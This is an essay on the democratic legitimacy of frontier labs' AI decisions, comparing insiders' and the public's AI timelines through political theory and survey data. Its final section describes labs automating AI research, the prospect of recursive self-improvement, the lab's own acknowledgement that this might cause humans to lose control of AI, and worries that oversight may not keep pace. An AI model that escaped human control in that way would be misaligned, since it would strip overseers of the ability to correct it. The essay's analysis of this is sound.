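# The gap between AI insiders' and the public's expectations as a problem of democratic legitimacy

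## What the legitimacy argument claims

A handful of companies, known in the field as frontier labs, train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many people who work at these labs expect AI to transform society within a few years. Most citizens expect slower or smaller change, at least in the United States, where researchers have gathered most of the evidence. The labs have to decide now how fast to go and which risks to accept, and they base these decisions largely on their own expectations. Political theorists and at least one lab's chief executive have asked what entitles the labs to decide this way.

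The objection behind that question, the legitimacy argument, has five premises:

1. Insiders expect transformative AI within years.
2. Most citizens do not.
3. The choices that labs and governments make on the insiders' expectation affect everyone and are hard to reverse.
4. Choices of that kind need authorisation by citizens who understand what is at stake.
5. Citizens have not given that authorisation.

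If all five hold, the choices lack a public mandate. The nearest published version is *AGI and Democracy* (2024), by Lazar and Pascal, a philosopher and a former White House adviser. They wrote that the builders of the most advanced systems expected to reach artificial general intelligence in two to five years, or 2026 to 2029 counting from early 2024. "A few people at very few companies" were making the choice to build it, and Lazar and Pascal thought it plainly undemocratic to let them make it alone. They wanted the public to decide whether to build such systems at all before debating guardrails, and they pointed to human cloning as a technology societies had chosen to hold back.

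Lazar and Pascal put little weight on what the public expects. They think the question of permission arises even for a reader who considers the forecasts hype, meaning claims that exceed the evidence and serve those who make them. The gap between insiders and citizens matters because a lab can argue that people vote, buy the products and could have objected by now. That defence is much weaker if most people do not expect what insiders forecast, because staying quiet about something they do not expect is not the same as agreeing to it.

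### The terms

An insider is a person who works, or recently worked, at a frontier lab. AI experts are a larger and different group. According to Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?*, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 authors and presenters from AI conferences as "AI experts" for a 2025 report, including specialists in business and ethics. Their answers are weak evidence of what OpenAI's staff believe.

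Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial or agricultural revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at most intellectual work, but definitions vary. Lazar and Pascal require it to match the median human at every cognitive function, while OpenAI, which they quote, describes systems "generally smarter than humans". People using different definitions may therefore predict different years for AGI's arrival without disagreeing about the technology. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

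A binding decision is democratically legitimate if, according to democratic theory, it was rightfully made, whether or not it turns out well. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the German political scientist Scharpf (1998) asks whether there are arguments that create a moral duty to obey a collective decision even against one's own preferences. A public mandate is a narrower concept, meaning that citizens have authorised a particular course of action, either directly or through elected representatives. Mandates vary in how much discretion they leave. In later work, Scharpf mentions a distinction between governments as "agents" and as "trustees" of the people. Roughly, an agent carries out instructions, while a trustee uses judgement on someone's behalf. Parliaments do both, so a mandate on AI need not involve a referendum.

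### Which premises are facts

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical, because surveys can check what insiders and citizens expect. Premise 1 can hold even if insiders are wrong, as long as they mean what they say. Their sincerity is disputed. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, holds that the promise of imminent AGI is skewing debates about AI's effects on society. CBS News reported that some in Silicon Valley accuse Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of overhyping risks to help his company. Amodei says his concerns are genuine. If the critics were right, citizens would still have a grievance, but about deception.

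Premise 3 is also empirical, but it is a forecast. How far the labs' choices reach, and how hard they are to undo, depends partly on whether the insiders are roughly right about the technology. This is awkward for the argument, because a citizen who expects little from AI has less reason to think that anyone is making momentous decisions. Such a citizen can still accept the premise on the ground that even a small chance of irreversible change justifies giving the public a say. So the argument needs the insiders' forecast to be plausible, but the forecast need not be probable.

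Premise 4 is the moral premise, and no survey could establish it. Premise 5 combines a factual claim with a judgement about what counts as authorisation. When the interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he answered "No one. Honestly, no one", as Fortune (2025) reported. A few months later Fortune (2026) quoted him as uneasy that power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident". Nobody disputes that the two men were not elected. But if a legislature knows what the labs are doing and lets them carry on, two people who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether this is authorisation by elected representatives or neglect, because what counts as authorisation has to come from a theory of democracy.

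### What citizens would need to learn and to decide

The theory that best fits the argument comes from the American political theorist Dahl (1989). *Democracy and its critics* sets out five standards for a democratic process: effective participation, equal votes, enlightened understanding, control of the agenda, and the inclusion of adults. Two of these standards apply directly to the gap.

Enlightened understanding is the condition that citizens have an adequate opportunity to learn what a decision would mean for them. Dahl's later restatement, *On Democracy* (1998), asks that each member of an association have "equal and effective opportunities for learning about the relevant alternative policies" and their likely consequences, within reasonable limits of time. Dahl explains why with a story about a new association whose members consider leaving all important decisions to the ablest and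 best informed among them. They refuse. Their spokesman argues that some members may know more about an issue at a given moment, but no one is so much wiser that his views should automatically prevail, and the others can learn. Treating people as equally qualified to decide therefore makes sense only if they have the chance to learn what they are deciding.

This is the democrat's answer to the old claim that the wise should rule, which Dahl called guardianship and discussed in two chapters of his 1989 book. A lab that pressed ahead because it understood AI better than voters did would be making the same claim.

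Dahl's condition, however, is that citizens have the opportunity to learn about the issue, so a difference of opinion does not prove that it has failed. It would be fully met if citizens had studied the evidence and still expected slow change. The complaint is stronger where labs hold evidence that outsiders cannot see, or where events move faster than people can inform themselves. If the insiders are right about the timing, citizens may have only a few years to learn within "reasonable limits of time."

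Agenda control is the condition that citizens decide which matters come up for decision. Dahl illustrated it with a proposal from the association's richest members. Everyone may speak, vote and inform themselves, but only on matters that an executive committee has put on the agenda, and only the largest property holders may sit on the committee. Such a rule meets the other standards in form but deprives them of substance. Lazar and Pascal make the same criticism of labs that invite public comment on their models, because the labs have already decided where comment is welcome. An easier way to keep a question off the agenda is to treat its answer as settled, so that there seems to be nothing to vote on. AlgorithmWatch, a group that scrutinises automated decision-making, observed in a position paper that many leading proponents of AI treat AGI and superintelligence as inevitable.

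Dahl did not think any state had ever fully met his standards, or was likely to. They are useful for judging how close a state comes. It is therefore unsurprising that decisions about AI fall short of them, and more useful to compare how far they fall short with how far other large decisions do.

### Consent or good results

Scharpf's account gives a defender of the labs more room to argue, because it allows legitimacy to depend partly on outcomes. He distinguishes two sources of legitimacy, using phrases from Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Input legitimacy is government by the people, which means that decisions should come from the authentic preferences of the citizens they bind. Output legitimacy is government for the people, which means that decisions should serve the common interest and solve problems that individuals and markets cannot solve alone.

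The legitimacy argument is almost entirely about input legitimacy. An insider could answer that a safe transition to powerful AI, with its benefits widely shared, would serve the public better than a vote by people who misjudge when it will come. Scharpf has moved some way in that direction. In a later essay in German, he wrote that on further reflection he would now give priority to output legitimacy, because the need to handle problems beyond the reach of voluntary cooperation is what justifies having rulers at all. Democracies also leave many decisions to unelected people. In *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, Moravcsik and Sangiovanni recount Scharpf's point that every advanced industrial democracy delegates constitutional adjudication, central banking, criminal prosecution and technical administration, and has good reasons to.

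The comparison with central banks helps the labs less than it first appears to. A legislature normally gives a central bank its task and can change it, so the public still authorises the bank indirectly. The labs have no such authorisation to set the pace of AI, though it is disputed whether a private company needs one when its decisions bind nobody in law. Scharpf's output legitimacy also includes protection against rulers who serve special interests, through courts, checks and balances, and accountability to voters. An unaccountable body that happened to produce good results would therefore meet only half of the standard. And because AI's results lie in the future, the labs' claim to output legitimacy rests on a promise that citizens have to take on the labs' word.

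Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a third category, "throughput", for the quality of what happens between input and output: accountability, transparency and openness to consultation. A lab that published its forecasts and plans would do better on throughput. But the law professor Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, warns against treating such openness as consent. He examined the long "constitution" in which Anthropic sets out the values of its model Claude, praised its seriousness and openness, and concluded that transparency "is not the same as democratic authorization". Publishing a document does not make its authors answerable to the people it affects. On this view, telling the public what insiders expect could help citizens understand the decision but would give them no more say in it.

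### Whose consent

Dahl and Scharpf both start from a group of citizens who govern themselves, but the effects of AI extend beyond any such group. Scharpf saw this problem in economics. When the German central bank set interest rates, it affected unemployment in France, where no voter had authorised it. Abiri similarly points out that Claude operates in dozens of countries, while a team in San Francisco determined its values.

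In the version of the all-affected principle that Fung and Gray (2024) discuss in *The All-Affected Principle*, everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. They trace the idea to a Roman-law maxim that what touches all must have the approval of all. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, puts it in personal terms: "I should want to have a say in decisions that significantly affect my life." Fung and Gray open with a case from a Neal Stephenson novel that resembles the situation of a frontier lab. A billionaire in Texas decides to cool the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Some regions gain, others get worse storms, and his own government does nothing. Even if all Americans approved, the people harmed abroad would have had no say.

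The legitimacy argument needs the all-affected principle to apply to companies as well as governments, and many theorists, including Fung and Gray, apply it to both. Dahl thought it was probably the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but he also asked whether heavy taxpayers should then get more votes because decisions affect them more, and whether Latin Americans should vote in US elections. The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts the radical reading, which gives everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects that the principle never makes clear what is wrong with being affected, and *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* adds that a right based on interests need not be an equal right.

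These objections still leave room for a modest use of the principle. Fung and Gray describe it as a tripwire, which signals that something may be wrong when a decision hurts people's important interests and they have no influence over it. Another theory may then explain what is wrong. For AI, this is enough to raise the question of legitimacy but not to determine who must consent. An American election could at most give an American mandate. That would do little to satisfy the South African columnist who, in Daily Maverick's *When did the rest of us consent to AI?*, called for a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity.

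### An invented example

A hypothetical case with invented figures can illustrate how much of the problem better information could solve. A government is considering a safeguard against the dangers of transformative AI. The safeguard costs 25 units whatever happens. It prevents losses of 100 units if transformative AI arrives by 2030, and nothing otherwise. If the probability of arrival by 2030 is *p*, the expected saving is 100 × *p* units, so the safeguard is worth having when *p* is above 25%. Everyone accepts this reasoning and all the values in it.

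Insiders put the probability of harm at 50%, so they expect the safeguard to save 50 units for 25 and they want it. Citizens put the probability at 10%, so they expect it to save 10 units for 25 and they oppose it. The two groups want opposite policies even though they care about the same things to the same degree.

If both groups instead put the probability at 30%, they can still differ over the cost. The citizens will bear it through higher prices and lost jobs, so they weigh it at 40 units, while the insiders weigh it at 25. The citizens' threshold is now 40%.

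| Dispute | Group | Probability by 2030 | Threshold | Net expected benefit | Wants the safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs differ | Insiders | 50% | 25% | +25 | Yes |
| Beliefs differ | Citizens | 10% | 25% | −15 | No |
| Values differ | Insiders | 30% | 25% | +5 | Yes |
| Values differ | Citizens | 30% | 40% | −10 | No |

Information could settle the dispute over beliefs, even without bringing the two groups to the same estimate. It would be enough for the citizens to move above 25%, or for the insiders to fall below it. The example doesn't establish which group is mistaken. The insiders' forecast is also information, but about what insiders think, so how far it should move anyone from 10% depends on how much the forecasters know and what they stand to gain.

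Better information about dates cannot settle the dispute over values. If new evidence pushed the shared probability above 40% or below 25%, both groups would want the same thing, but they would still weigh the safeguard's drawbacks differently and would disagree again over the next safeguard with different drawbacks. The deficit model assumes that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks information, so it does not explain this dispute. According to a researcher interviewed by Communications of the ACM, a University College London survey found that AI researchers attributed public distrust of AI to a lack of information.

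Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, proposes that the public define values and priorities and that experts handle the technical implementation. In the example, the public would set the threshold. But estimating the probability falls to neither group, since the probability is neither a value nor a matter of implementation. The people best placed to estimate it may be the insiders, whose employers profit when insiders are believed.

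The example also shows that the lack of a public mandate is an obstacle to slowing AI development as well as to speeding it up. The legitimacy argument is usually directed at labs that move too fast, but here the insiders want caution and the voters will not pay for it. If the government imposes the safeguard anyway and the insiders turn out to be right, it will have served its citizens by their own values but against their expressed will. In Scharpf's terms, it would have output legitimacy without input legitimacy.

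## What insiders and the public expect

The first two premises of the legitimacy argument concern what insiders and citizens expect. The best evidence on the public comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose organisers put the same questions to AI experts, people with a record of accurate forecasts and members of the US public. On most questions, the public expects slower change than the experts do. But few of these experts work at frontier labs, and their median date for AGI is more than twenty years later than the dates some lab leaders have given. The evidence on insiders consists mostly of lab leaders' public statements.

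### How the panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, launched the panel in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and first three waves. The institute invited experts policymakers would be likely to consult, and 339 of them completed at least one of those waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It added 60 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public.

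Unlike ordinary polls, which ask for opinions, the institute's surveys mostly ask for numbers that can later be checked, such as the share of US working hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. The institute supplies background data with the questions and ties rewards to proper scoring rules, formulas that give forecasters the best score, on average, when they report what they believe. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median member of the public spent 29, compared with the ten to fifteen minutes the Pew Research Center aims for in its main US panel.

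That level of effort makes the public sample unusual. The institute recruited mainly from people who had stuck with its earlier, demanding projects. It then sought out more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended with high school, and weighted the answers to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party. This weighting can't correct for having too many people who enjoy spending half an hour on forecasts. The rest of the public may expect less from AI or have vaguer views. Murphy and colleagues checked whether carelessness explained the public's lower forecasts by comparing members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not. Neither group systematically expected more progress.

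### What the panel expects

In the first three waves, the experts expected more progress than the public on most questions. The median expert predicted that people would use generative AI in 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 10%. However, the two groups' forecasts overlap a great deal. Murphy and colleagues found that a randomly chosen expert was 16% more likely than chance to predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public, or roughly 58 times in 100 instead of 50.

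The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Two of its questions concerned the longest software tasks that an AI model completes 80% of the time, as measured by a benchmark from the organisation METR. A task's length is the time a skilled human would need to complete it.

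| Wave 8 question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longest task at 80% success by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which AI does eight-hour tasks at 80% success (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expected impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale (mean) | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Share expecting a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

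The public, experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same forecast for the end of 2026. The best model managed 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and all three groups expected that figure to at least double within about eight months. (METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.) The forecasts diverge after 2026. Going by median forecasts, the public expected the rise from 3 hours to 8, a factor of about 2.7, to take about ten years. The experts expected a slightly smaller increase to take three or four years, and the superforecasters expected it to take one or two.

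These medians come from separate questions, so the comparison is rough, and the agreement about 2026 may partly reflect the background figures that the institute supplied. Still, the public in this sample seems to disagree with the experts mainly about whether progress will slow soon. If that is right, showing people what current models can do would not by itself close the gap.

The ten-point scale is the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is for a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The gap between the experts' 8.06 and the public's 7.25 is therefore most of the distance between electricity and credit cards.

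Transformative AI corresponds roughly to level 9 or above. In the first wave, in mid-2025, experts on average gave this a 32% probability by 2040, and the public gave it 22%. In wave 8 the experts' average was 35%. So the average expert did not think transformative AI by 2040 was likely, though even the average member of the public thought it possible. Premise 2 holds for these citizens, but it would also hold for most of the experts.

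The gap has widened a little. Among people who answered in both waves, the mean rose over nine months by 0.20 levels for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters, but by only 0.07 for the public. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had become less favourable after two years of improvement. On several tasks, more Americans than before said AI did about as well as people, and fewer said it did better. These answers concern present performance, but they give no sign that the public is catching up with the experts' rising forecasts.

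### A question that did not measure probability

One result from the first wave seemed to show how likely the experts thought the insiders' picture was. The institute had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble this scenario, and a 28% chance for the slow one.

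The institute had instead asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a forum post from November 2025, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be fast enough for the whole panel to call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both might answer 23%, although only the second considers rapid progress a real possibility.

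A co-author of the report defended the method on the grounds that no objective fact settles which scenario fits best, so the panel's later judgement stands in for one and lets the institute reward accurate answers. That is a reasonable way to score forecasters, but it doesn't make a forecast of the panel's opinion a probability of the event itself. A forum user called titotal helped persuade the institute of this and set out the error in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say progress was rapid.

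The post also criticised the choice of scenarios, and that disagreement is unresolved. Even in the slow-progress scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced human eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents had no scenario in which AI stagnated, so the options may have pulled their answers upwards. The report's author replied that the slow scenario also covers anything slower, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached it. If so, the answers mix forecasts about 2030 with disagreements about what AI could do in 2025.

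The error does not affect the wave 8 results. That wave's AGI question also relies on the panel's later judgement, but the institute asked directly for a probability.

### Experts are not insiders

That question asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute required a commercially available system that could do mainly non-physical jobs. In every such occupation, it had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the same results gives a different test, based on comparison with top human performance. The median expert put the probability at 80%. Assuming the panel does reach that agreement, the median forecast year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

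The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree before 2100. Assuming it does, experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall probability of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, reaching 50% only in the late 2050s. Combining medians like this is crude, but it shows that "experts expect AGI by 2050" slightly overstates their confidence.

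Lab leaders have given much earlier dates. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things. In the same month Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more cautious, saying in August 2025 that something one could reasonably call AGI was perhaps five to ten years away, possibly at the lower end, which means 2030 to 2035. Murphy and colleagues summarise the lab leaders' predictions as human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, but Hassabis's estimate falls outside that range.

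Different definitions explain part of the gap between the leaders' dates and 2050. The panel's test limits cost and requires a majority of experts to recognise the achievement, which could happen years afterwards. Altman specified no such test. Amodei's description is about as demanding as the panel's, but his date is more than twenty years earlier. The leaders also spoke eight to fifteen months before wave 8, though experts' forecasts of impact rose only slightly over most of that period.

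The expectations of the labs' ordinary staff are less clear. Only 20 of the panel's 339 experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of the people the institute invited but 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues gave those who responded more weight, bringing their share to 16%, but this cannot correct the results if the employees who did not respond think differently. None of the surveys in this debate used a representative sample of lab employees, and it is unclear whether anyone has run such a survey.

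Murphy and colleagues found few significant differences between the panel's industry respondents and its computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. Perhaps many lab employees are less confident about short timelines than their chief executives. But the most confident employees may have been too busy to respond, and most of the industry group did not work at a frontier lab. The leaders' expectations probably matter more for the legitimacy argument, since leaders make the decisions. Premise 1 is therefore fairly safe for Amodei and Altman, if they mean what they say, but mostly untested for their employees.

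The disagreement between leaders and experts also complicates any plan to close the gap by informing the public. A citizen who adopted the median expert's view would expect more from AI than most citizens do and would still disagree with Amodei by decades. The experts also disagree with each other. In 2025, they were asked how likely it was that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of them gave a probability above 81%, and another quarter gave a probability below 30%.

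### Polls that conflict with each other

Other surveys make it harder to say that insiders expect a lot and the public expects little. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, which tracks American attitudes to AI, found that the public expected AGI very soon. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) found that most Swedes did not expect it at all. In an October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov poll, described in Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025), Americans seemed to expect both that AI would overtake people and that it would not.

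| Survey | What respondents had to judge | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentience Institute, US, 2023 | When AGI will exist | Median: in 2 years |
| Sentience Institute, US, 2023 | When superintelligence will exist | Median: in 5 years |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, Sweden, 2024 | Whether AI will lead to computers or robots that can do all types of jobs as well as humans | 28.4% said yes |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, Sweden, 2024 | Whether AI will lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% said yes |
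| Yahoo/YouGov, US, 2025 | AI will never surpass human intelligence | 61% said likely |
| Yahoo/YouGov, US, 2025 | AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 64% said likely |
| Yahoo/YouGov, US, 2025 | AI will become so advanced that humans cannot control it | 63% said likely |

The 2023 result appears to reverse the gap, but the Sentience Institute gave its respondents no definitions. The median American expected AGI by about 2025. In December 2023, forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, expected it in 2032, and a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that year gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The Sentience Institute's respondents expected AGI three years before "human-level" AI, so many of them probably took AGI to mean something less than human-level. Someone who thought it meant a chatbot that can discuss any subject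 could reasonably have expected it by 2025.

Defining the technology makes survey results comparable only if the surveys use the same definition. In an early US survey, GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, respondents had to imagine machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had to imagine a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional. Someone who answered both with the same views about the technology would give a later date for the second.

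The Swedish researchers, who surveyed 1,026 people between June and October 2024, suspect that their own wording made people more sceptical. They defined AGI as the ability to do all types of jobs, which includes plumbing and nursing. They point to the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose date for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116 when the question was about automating all occupations instead of outperforming humans at every task, though the two descriptions sound nearly equivalent. The inclusion of physical jobs might also explain why more Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines able to do every job, since a system could conceivably outthink everyone and still be bad at manual work.

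Even so, the Swedish study is better evidence for premise 2 than the 2023 American survey, because the researchers told people what they were judging before asking for dates. Only about 13% expected machines to do all jobs within ten years, and about 10% expected uncontrollable superintelligence by then. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly tended to expect superintelligence slightly later. That correlation is weak, but it conflicts with the deficit model, which implies that better-informed people would give dates closer to the insiders'.

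The Yahoo/YouGov results are not necessarily contradictory. AI could match people at every intellectual task without ever surpassing them. It is harder to see how AI could never surpass human intelligence and also be too intellectually advanced for humans to control. If everyone rated both statements, at least 24% of respondents must have called both likely, because 61% and 63% add up to 124%. A person who gives each statement even odds might call both "somewhat likely." People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. If that happened here, a poll with only the statement about losing control would have produced a headline that the public expects superintelligence, and a poll with only the "never" statement would have produced the opposite.

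Answers also depend on which human AI is compared with, and a question about "human intelligence" leaves that choice to each respondent. In July 2026 YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* compared AI's current thinking with that of different people. For the average person, 33% of Americans said AI was better and 29% said it was worse. For Trump, 52% said AI was better. For the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, more people said AI was worse than said it was better.

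The response format can matter even more than the wording of a question. *A major flaw* recounts a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute on the chance of human extinction by 2100. When respondents answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered as "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million. An author of the panel's report pointed out that very small probabilities are unusually hard to state. The effect on questions about AGI is therefore probably much smaller, but pollsters rarely ask the same question in two formats to check.

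More recent polling has the same difficulties. YouGov (2026), in *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems*, asked Americans on 21 November whether AI would be able to solve problems that defeat the best human mathematicians. According to CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic had claimed the day before that he had solved the generalised Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's model Claude. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed the solution, which runs to roughly 250,000 pages. Respondents could answer yes because they believed the claim or because they expected AI to succeed by 2100. Since YouGov's question gives no date, the answers don't show whether the public shares the insiders' timing or merely thinks AI will get there eventually.

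The panel's question about Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, did have a date, so the forecasts can be scored. The median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance by 2040. *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk persuasion tournament* found that in an earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress but were more accurate overall than educated members of the public.

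### Speed and benefit

Two of the best-known gaps between AI experts and the American public, from Pew and from Stanford's annual AI Index, concern whether AI will do good. In February 2026 Pew again asked US adults about AI's impact over the next twenty years, and published the result in *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative than positive* (2026). As Murphy and colleagues note, Pew asks for opinions about AI's impact without specifying a measurable outcome. A person who expects mass unemployment by 2030 and a person who expects slightly worse customer service can both choose "somewhat negative". So the gap Pew found is real, but it is weak evidence that the public expects slow change.

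The panel shows that expectations about the speed of AI progress, the size of its impact and its benefit can vary independently. Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks two years earlier than the experts did, yet they expected a slightly smaller impact by 2040. They were the most optimistic group, with 69.8% predicting a positive effect on the US. The public and the experts nearly agreed on one question about harm. About two-thirds of each group expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with about half of the superforecasters.

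On jobs, the public may expect more disruption than the experts do. CBS News and YouGov found in May 2026 that a majority of Americans expected AI to take away jobs in the US. In 2025, the panel's median expert still expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% on the existing trend. The questions differ, and people who expect job losses may be thinking of the 2040s. But it would be wrong to say that these Americans expect little change from AI.

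What citizens expect from AI affects which complaint they could make against the labs. Dahl's condition of enlightened understanding applies to people who expect little from AI. Someone who already expects large and harmful change, and sees the labs go ahead anyway, knows enough to object. Her complaint is about agenda control, and telling her the insiders' timelines would not resolve it.

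## The labs' decision to automate AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic are both working to automate AI research by having AI systems develop their own successors. If they succeed, each generation of models could help build the next one faster. The end point would be recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and trains its successor without human help. Anthropic acknowledged in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that this might increase the risk of humans losing control of AI. So by a lab's own account, this choice could affect people who have nothing to do with the labs.

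### Two goals, measured by the companies that set them

In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said on a company livestream that OpenAI expected to have AI that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared that it had reached its first goal, a "research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that works under people's direction and can handle clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. The goal for March 2028 is an automated researcher that works under human supervision.

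OpenAI doesn't state how often a system has to succeed to count as an intern. It reports that over the previous six months, more than half of its agents' successes on tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI also measures how much it uses its agents. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. OpenAI cautions that some of these figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret, partly because the steps that are hardest to automate increasingly delay the rest.

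Even so, OpenAI is working to a very different timetable from the one most citizens seem to expect. The median member of the public in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks in 2037. OpenAI was claiming that AI could complete research tasks of a few days in 2026. The real difference is smaller than eleven years, because the panel's question required success 80% of the time and OpenAI's definition sets no success rate, but it is unlikely to be small.

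Eleven days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published a different kind of measure, its R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. (A Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives 1% in March.) Claude led or collaborated with staff on more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

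Anthropic built the index from its own records, including Slack messages. It measures the share of the work that Claude leads, not how much faster research gets done. The pace of research might barely change if Claude leads the most routine quarter of the work, but it could change a lot if that quarter had been delaying everything else.

OpenAI and Anthropic each chose what to measure and measured it themselves. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data, mostly benchmark results, may miss the broader consequences of automation. They want to know whether automation speeds up AI's capabilities more than its safety, and whether human oversight can keep pace. Anthropic has published one relevant measurement, the share of its AI research computing power that went to safety work. In a sample week in July, that share was about 6% overall and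 about 12% for research driven by AI itself. The company calls these figures conservative because it classed work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally.

OpenAI argues that automating research would make advanced intelligence cheaper and could help solve the problem of keeping AI safe. But it says these reasons don't settle whether to pursue rapid self-improvement, and that whether and how to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks". OpenAI thus comes close to making the legitimacy argument itself, though it is one of the companies the argument criticises. It doesn't explain who would make these choices, or what it would do in March 2028 if nobody had made them. On a generous reading, a supervised AI researcher falls well short of rapid self-improvement, so the public could still decide before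 the important step. But an automated researcher is also most of what a lab would need for rapid self-improvement, so OpenAI would have largely built it before the public decided.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, dates from 2023. The company used to describe it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that omits this language.

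The old pledge was weaker than it sounded. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, point to an escape clause in a footnote. As broadened in the policy's second version, the clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. They note that many people had taken the pledge as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

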